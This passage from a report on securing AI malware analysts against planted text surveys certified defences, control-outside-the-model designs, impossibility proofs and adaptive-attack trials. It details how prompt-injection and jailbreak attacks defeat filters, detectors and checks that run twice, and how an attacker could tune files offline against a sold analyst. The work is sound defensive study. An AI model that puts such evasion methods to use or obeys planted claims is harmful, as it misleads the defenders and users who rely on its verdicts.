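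These results support only a narrow conclusion about planted text. Unit 42 selected the samples because they used AI or AI branding, not because they contained text aimed at AI analysts. The data from customers' computers covers December 2024 to June 2025, before Hades, macOS.Gaslight and GuardBreaker appeared. The company also searched for samples already identified, so the results can't measure how much unknown malware got through. But the figures show that checks can catch malware in daily use without relying on a program's description of itself.

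### Analysts that keep a chain of evidence

Project Ire's validator checks the system's report against the log of its findings, which Microsoft calls a chain of evidence. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire*, the aim is to make the system "stop at the evidence boundary". In one early case, the system mistook a function for a defence against debugging. The validator flagged the claim as unsupported, and the report described it as a possibility the system could not fully confirm. In a test on Windows drivers, Project Ire caught 83% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless ones, a much better result than on the hard files described earlier.

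Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a more recent case, a Windows backdoor containing misleading text. Only one of 72 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it on 28 May 2026. One function had a name that suggested it removed a network filter driver, but its code set the program to start when the user logged on. Project Ire noted the suspicious name without claiming that the program intercepted network traffic. The file also contained a string naming a known hacking group. Microsoft points out that such a string could bias an AI analyst, but Project Ire didn't attribute the malware to that group.

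Project Ire reached its "malicious" verdict using only decompiler-based tools, so carefully checking claims against code can work without running the program. But this is one case that Microsoft chose to publish. The misleading text also made the program look more dangerous, so the case didn't test whether Project Ire would be fooled by text that made a malicious program look harmless.

Some entries in Project Ire's chain of evidence are a model's summaries of functions. If planted text corrupted a summary, a report based on it would still match the chain, and a validator that compared only the report and the chain might find nothing wrong. The chain should therefore link each summary to the code, so that another tool or a person can check it. It should also record which entries came from the same source, since several summaries could repeat one planted claim.

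Other researchers have adopted the same principle. *Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"* (2025) presents MalEval, a framework for testing whether models support their claims about malware with specific code. The paper argues that without such evidence a reviewer can't easily tell genuine reasoning from plausible guesswork. *LCC-LLM* (2026) describes an AI analyst that uses output from reverse-engineering tools, verifies claims, and runs a quality check before it releases an answer.

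*Malaika* (2026) reconstructs a program's behaviour from evidence scattered through its code. It reports more precise results than earlier systems built on language models, and more conservative judgments than the leading general-purpose agents. This caution should mean fewer unsupported accusations, but it helps an attacker if the pipeline lets "unknown" files through.

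## What can be guaranteed against an attacker who adapts

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a system's answer, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. RobustRAG's certificate holds when the attacker controls no more than a set number of passages. Others hold when the attacker can add only a set amount of text to a single input, which is closer to the situation of someone who plants text in a program.

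### Erasing text until the original reappears

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) developed an early certificate of this kind in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. Their procedure, erase-and-check, protects chatbots from disguised requests. An attacker might add 20 tokens of gibberish to the end of a forbidden request so that a safety filter no longer flags it. Erase-and-check deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a fixed maximum, and runs the filter on every version. It blocks the request if the filter flags any of them.

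The guarantee follows because, if the attacker added no more tokens than the procedure deletes, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. The filter will therefore catch whatever it would have caught without the added tokens. With Llama 2 as the filter, that was 92% of the harmful requests in the test, and the figure holds for every possible ending of up to 20 tokens. The procedure also accepted 97% of harmless requests.

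The certificate covers only one kind of error, a harmful input that passes as safe. This suits malware analysis, where an attacker seldom wants a harmless file to look malicious.

The amount of computation needed depends on where the attacker can put the text, because one of the shortened versions has to be the clean artefact. The table gives rough figures for a program of 10,000 tokens.

| Planted text | Readings needed |
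|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens at the end | 100 |
| One block of up to 100 tokens, anywhere | 1 million |
| Two such blocks, anywhere | 500 billion |
| Up to 100 single tokens, scattered | More than 10²⁴¹ |

Even on short chatbot requests with a small, fast filter, Kumar and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per request to cover two scattered tokens and 28 seconds to cover six. More readings also make false alarms more likely, because one mistake by the filter in a million readings is enough to flag a harmless file.

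A pipeline can do much better if it knows where the planted text must be. Two scripts that differ only in their comments become identical once software removes the comments. The analyst's verdict on the stripped script therefore can't depend on the comments, however long or persuasive they are. A rule that flags every script whose stripped version looks malicious gives the same kind of guarantee as erase-and-check, and needs only one extra reading. But the guarantee covers only comments, so an attacker who knows the rule will move the text into strings and names. The rule also can't catch malware that the analyst would miss in stripped code.

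### Voting over damaged copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), working on the same chatbot problem, noticed that the strings of odd characters produced by automated attacks usually stop working after a few random typos. Their method, *SmoothLLM*, makes several copies of the request, randomly changes a small share of the characters in each, runs the model on all of them and goes with the majority.

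Its original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least *k* of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this rarely holds. On two small models, the success rate of attacks fell steeply as more characters changed but never reached zero. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack with at least *k* changed characters succeeds with probability at most *ε*. If *α* is the chance that one copy resists the attack, and *N* copies vote, then:

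chance that the defence works = Σ C(*N*, *t*) *α*ᵗ (1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*

In their example, the attacker wrote 100 of the request's 240 characters, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. They set *k* at 6 and *ε* at 5%, based on their measurements on Llama 2. The chance that at least six of the 24 changes fall in the attacker's part is 97.8%, so each copy resists with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. With ten copies, the formula gives a chance of successful defence above 99.99%.

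That number depends on the 5%, which came from one kind of attack on one model. Six typos would hardly weaken a false claim in plain English. If the claim still worked in 90% of the copies with six or more changes, the same calculation would guarantee a successful defence only about 0.15% of the time, because the vote makes the more likely result in a single copy even more likely overall. Robey and colleagues saw a milder version of this with attacks written in ordinary sentences, whose success rate only halved on two of their models. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker can't adjust the text while the copies are running.

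SmoothLLM takes little compute for a defence of this type, at up to about 20 model calls per request, but it makes the model less accurate. In one setting, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The loss could be worse for an AI analyst, since a single changed character can turn working code into an error or one web address into another.

### Certificates for malware detectors

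The strongest certificates for malware apply to conventional detectors, which are machine-learning programs that don't read text as language. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) protects MalConv, a neural network that classifies programs from their raw bytes. RS-Del makes many copies of a file, deletes most of the bytes from each at random, and takes a vote among MalConv's classifications of the copies.

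Suppose each copy loses 99.5% of its bytes and an attacker has inserted 128 bytes, enough for about 20 English words. The chance that a copy contains none of the inserted bytes is 0.995¹²⁸, or 53%. If the detector classifies nearly all copies of the unaltered file as malicious, it will also classify more than half the copies of the altered file as malicious, so the majority verdict stays the same whatever the 128 bytes are.

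Huang and colleagues report that RS-Del classified 91% of files correctly with a guarantee against any 128 single-byte changes, including deletions and substitutions. It had to read each file roughly a thousand times. Their proof holds even against an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the model, the method and the source of randomness.

The limit on size is severe, though. The fake system messages in macOS.Gaslight take up 3.5 kilobytes, and at the same deletion rate only one copy in about 40 million would be free of them. For most copies to be clean, 99.98% of the file would have to be deleted, leaving about 200 bytes of a one-megabyte program. MalConv can learn to classify files with most of their bytes missing, but a language model could hardly follow the program's logic from what was left.

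Later work extends these guarantees to other kinds of change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) divides a file into chunks so that inserted content affects only a limited number of them. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) use 2,381 measurements of each Windows program, such as byte counts and lists of imported libraries. They group related measurements, blank out a fifth of the groups, add noise to some of the others and take a vote over 50 such versions. Their certificate covers attackers who rewrite a program's code without changing what it does, as long as the measurements don't shift too far.

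These detectors can still be fooled, but not by persuasion. A sentence describing a program as a security product only changes a few string statistics. A certified conventional detector is therefore useful alongside an AI analyst, because planted text that convinces the analyst has no special effect on the detector.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) offers what it calls the first certificates for text generated by language models, including an agent's tool calls. They protect against tampering with the training data, so they could help with a poisoned model but don't cover text planted in a file. No published certificate seems to cover a language model's verdict on a whole program that may contain a persuasive false claim. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes guaranteed robustness to prompt injection as an open problem.

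### Guaranteed actions, unguaranteed verdicts

A different kind of guarantee comes from not letting the model that reads hostile text control the system. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) compare several such designs in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. CaMeL fixes the plan before the model sees any untrusted data, FIDES labels data by how much it can be trusted, and Progent checks each tool call against written rules. In all three, ordinary software decides whether an action may go ahead.

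A malware analysis pipeline could follow such a fixed plan. Software opens the file and passes it to a model that has no tools. The model returns one of four labels, and software stores the label under the file's identifier. As long as the software has no flaws, text planted in the file can't make this system delete evidence, contact an outside server or change another file's label. The attacker can influence only which of the four labels the model returns, but could still get malware labeled "benign".

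The guarantee stops there because the plan must use a value from the hostile file. A payment system can take the recipient and amount from its user and ignore those on an invoice, but an analyst has no trusted copy of the answer. Narisetty and colleagues point out that these designs do not defend against attacks that produce misleading text, and that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded such attacks from its aims.

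An older rule, from a 1977 security model by Kenneth Biba, offers one way to use such a verdict. Anyone who has read untrusted data becomes untrusted too, and may not authorise an important action. An analyst that has read a stranger's file could therefore hold the file back but not release it. Release would require evidence from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a confirmed record of who built the program. A false pass would then have no effect by itself. The burden is heavy, since most files are harmless and every one of them would need that other evidence. If the evidence is a person's approval, people may also start approving files without much thought.

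The labels must also be correct. Narisetty and colleagues warn that one form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. In a malware pipeline, decompiler output is easy to mislabel because it comes from the defender's own tool but contains the attacker's strings.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Some limits apply to every analyst, human or machine. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. Fred Cohen applied similar reasoning to computer viruses in the 1980s. Suppose someone had a perfect virus detector. An attacker could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then spreads if the verdict is "harmless" and does nothing if it is "virus", so either verdict would be wrong.

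The theorem rules out an analyst that always finishes and is right about every program, but an analyst could still be right about nearly all the programs people write, or answer "unknown" when it can't tell. A defender can also refuse programs that don't come with a proof of safety, or block harmful actions as they happen. The theorem doesn't prevent a defender from removing planted text either, since a parser can determine exactly which parts of a script are comments.

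In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on what filters can detect. Their main result uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message and takes little work to create but a long series of calculations to solve. They construct a language model that solves such puzzles and obeys the hidden messages, and they show how to disguise the puzzles as ordinary prompts. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

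They concede that the model in the proof is contrived, and the theorem doesn't imply that filters fail on any particular commercial model. In practice, it rules out a fast, low-compute screen guaranteed to protect every possible analyst. In a real example of the same imbalance, small screening models let the PuzzleMask attack through, while GPT-5 decoded it. The theorem doesn't rule out a filter that has as much computing time as the analyst, or one that can inspect the analyst's internal workings. A pipeline can also still check text that the analyst's tools have decoded.

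A companion theorem on output filters describes harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues add that the problem arises only where harm is hard to recognise, because otherwise an output filter is trivial to build. A false "benign" verdict is hard to recognise, because checking it means analysing the file again.

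*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a wrapper, software that rewrites a prompt before the model sees it, can't make every output strictly safe if it also preserves the model's usefulness and treats similar prompts similarly. Roughly, a wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must also leave unchanged some prompts on the edge of being unsafe, because there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to them. The result doesn't apply to defences that give up some usefulness, such as stripping every comment, which alters honest files too.

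The argument closest to an AI analyst's situation comes from Sahar Abdelnabi and Eugene Bagdasarian in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, from May 2026. It concerns claims that an agent can't check. Imagine two situations that look identical to the agent. An email reports that a manager has approved a refund, and in one situation this is true while in the other an attacker made it up. If the agent pays with probability *p*, then:

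chance of paying the attacker + chance of refusing the honest request = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

More training can't help, because the agent has the same information in both cases. At least one of the two error rates must be 50% or more.

In log analysis, the claim might be that an administrator authorised an unusual login. In program analysis, it might be that the computer's owner agreed to have remote-control software installed. The program file can be identical whether or not the owner agreed, so analysing the code cannot show whether they did.

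Despite the paper's title, the theorem applies only where such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say it doesn't prove that one exists in every deployment. Checking the claim against a trusted record makes the two situations look different, which removes the forced trade-off. Many false claims about malware can be checked this way because the code itself contradicts them. One example is a claim that code doesn't record keystrokes, although an analyst with a limited budget may run out of time before finding the contradiction. The argument does rule out making up for missing evidence with a clever prompt or training method.

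### Trials in which the attacker adapts

Most defences have not been proven to work, so the evidence for them comes from failed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by researchers at several AI companies and universities, tested how reliable that evidence was for 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers used automated methods that propose an attack, score the result and improve the next attempt. They also used a competition with more than 500 human participants.

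Two of the defences only change the prompt. One uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1% on a fixed set of attacks, but above 95% for both defences when an automated search adapted to each one. For a model trained specifically to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four separate injection detectors let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

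The MELON result matters most for checks that run an analysis twice. MELON compares an agent's real run with one that masks the user's request. On one model, a search for attack text that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded in 76% of cases, because it happened to find text that took effect only in the real run. A search that used full knowledge of MELON succeeded in 95%. Any check whose second run still includes the planted text is open to this attack, because the text can affect the two runs differently. The text can't affect a second run if software has removed it first.

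On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time, so a defence that survives an automated attack may still fail against a patient person.

In April 2026, Deep and colleagues reported a defence that did hold. They hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had an attacking model try to extract them, improving its attempts between rounds. Five defences that relied on a model broke after 39 to 277 rounds of ten attacks each. The two configurations with an output filter, which blocked any reply that repeated part of the instructions, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

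The filter could work because the defender knew the secrets. Ordinary code can search a reply for an exact string, and no argument will change the result of the search. A false verdict contains no such string, since the word "benign" is the same whether it is right or wrong. The result may also flatter the filter somewhat. The scoring software looked for exact strings too, so a secret that the model had spelled backwards would probably have escaped both. (Most of the researchers work for a company that sells tools for this kind of testing.)

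Narisetty and colleagues ran a smaller trial of Progent in June 2026. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a weak model by current standards, on simulated banking, messaging and office tasks. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then wrote an attack aimed at Progent's weak point, a language model that can loosen the rules as the agent works, but it succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

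That is encouraging for designs that put control outside the model, but the attack may simply have been weak. It disguised the harmful action as routine, which apparently also made the agent less likely to carry it out. The researchers tried one hand-written template and say that an automatically tuned attack could do better. With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls.

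### What a fair test has to state

A success rate means little without a description of the attacker. The table compares three of the trials.

| Trial | What the attacker knew | Tries | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant (*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*) | The assistant's instructions | Up to 45 emails per case | A judge model's score and comments |
| Hidden secrets (Deep and colleagues) | That the instructions probably held credentials | Up to 5,000 per run | The model's replies |
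| Progent (Narisetty and colleagues) | How the defence works | One template | None between attempts |

In the email trial, ready-made messages got an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an unauthorised reply in under 1% of cases. After an attacking model revised its messages in response to feedback, the rate was 96.7%. Reporting only the lower figure would be accurate but very misleading.

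A description of what the attacker knows about an AI analyst should cover the model, the prompt and the check, including exactly what the check strips or compares. The safest assumption is that the attacker knows all of it. *The Attacker Moves Second* separates three levels of access: the model's internal workings, its output with numerical scores, and its output alone. An attacker who sees the probability of "malicious" fall from 99% to 90% knows that a revision helped, while one who sees only the label learns nothing until the label changes.

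An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once grows with the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in a test with adaptive attacks on coding agents. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, so a claim of "under 5%" would have understated the risk from a persistent attacker. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so some cases were evidently much harder than others.

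Short tests can also miss a weakness altogether. In the trial with hidden secrets, only the undefended baseline was fully broken within 25 rounds. The defences that broke later did so abruptly, after long periods in which nearly every attack had scored zero. The rule that no failures in *n* cases implies a failure rate below about 3/*n* doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the cases are independent. An adaptive attacker's next attempt depends on what the attacker learned from the last one.

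In a test of an AI analyst, each altered program must still do its harmful work, since a broken program that evades detection is not a successful attack. An attack should count as successful only if the analyst passes the harmful program and nothing raises an alarm. The report should also give the false alarm rate on harmless files at the same settings. The results should be graded against files already known to be harmful or harmless, because a model that grades them can also be fooled.

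How often a model warns users about attacks is worth measuring separately from how often it resists them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two versions of a Llama model to summarise emails and report anything suspicious. Neither version followed the instructions planted in the emails. The ordinary version flagged 89.8% of them, but the one with extra training against injection flagged only 54.6%. A test that counted only successful attacks would have rated the two equally, although the second warned its users far less often.

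### Studying a widely sold analyst offline

An attacker can often get favorable conditions for this kind of search by buying a popular product, opening a trial account or taking over a customer's computer. If the product runs on the customer's own machines, the attacker can test thousands of versions of a file without the vendor noticing and release only the one that passes, so the defender never sees the failed attempts. At ten cents a reading, a search that succeeds once in a thousand tries costs about $100.

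A vendor that keeps the analyst on its own servers can watch for hundreds of nearly identical files from one account, which are a strong hint that somebody is tuning an attack. The vendor can also limit submissions and give new customers only a label, without the detailed explanation that tools such as Wu and Nita-Rotaru's ALIBI use to improve their text.

The attacker can then practise on a different model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails written against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried them unchanged on three other models. About nine in ten still worked on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and just under two-thirds worked on GPT-5.4. The emails made false claims of permission, so the rates for malware could differ, but these results suggest that hiding which model a product uses gives only modest protection.

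Frequent updates help because an attack tuned to last month's analyst may fail on this month's. They help more if the vendor also runs the new version on files that the old one passed. The update process needs protection too. *Rapid Poison* examined a system that has a language model write variations on newly observed attacks and then trains a safety classifier on those variations. Text planted in the observed attacks could corrupt the variations, so that the retrained classifier raised false alarms on harmless material.

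Defenders can also make each customer's analyst slightly different. If all customers used the same one, a file tuned to get past it would get past everybody. Suppose instead that each installation picks independently at random from many ways of stripping and dividing a file, and the attacker's best text gets past 80% of them. The chance that this text gets past all of 20 customers is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, and the first customer to raise an alarm can warn the others. This works well against a campaign like Hades, which spread through public packages, but an attacker with a single target would still succeed 80% of the time.
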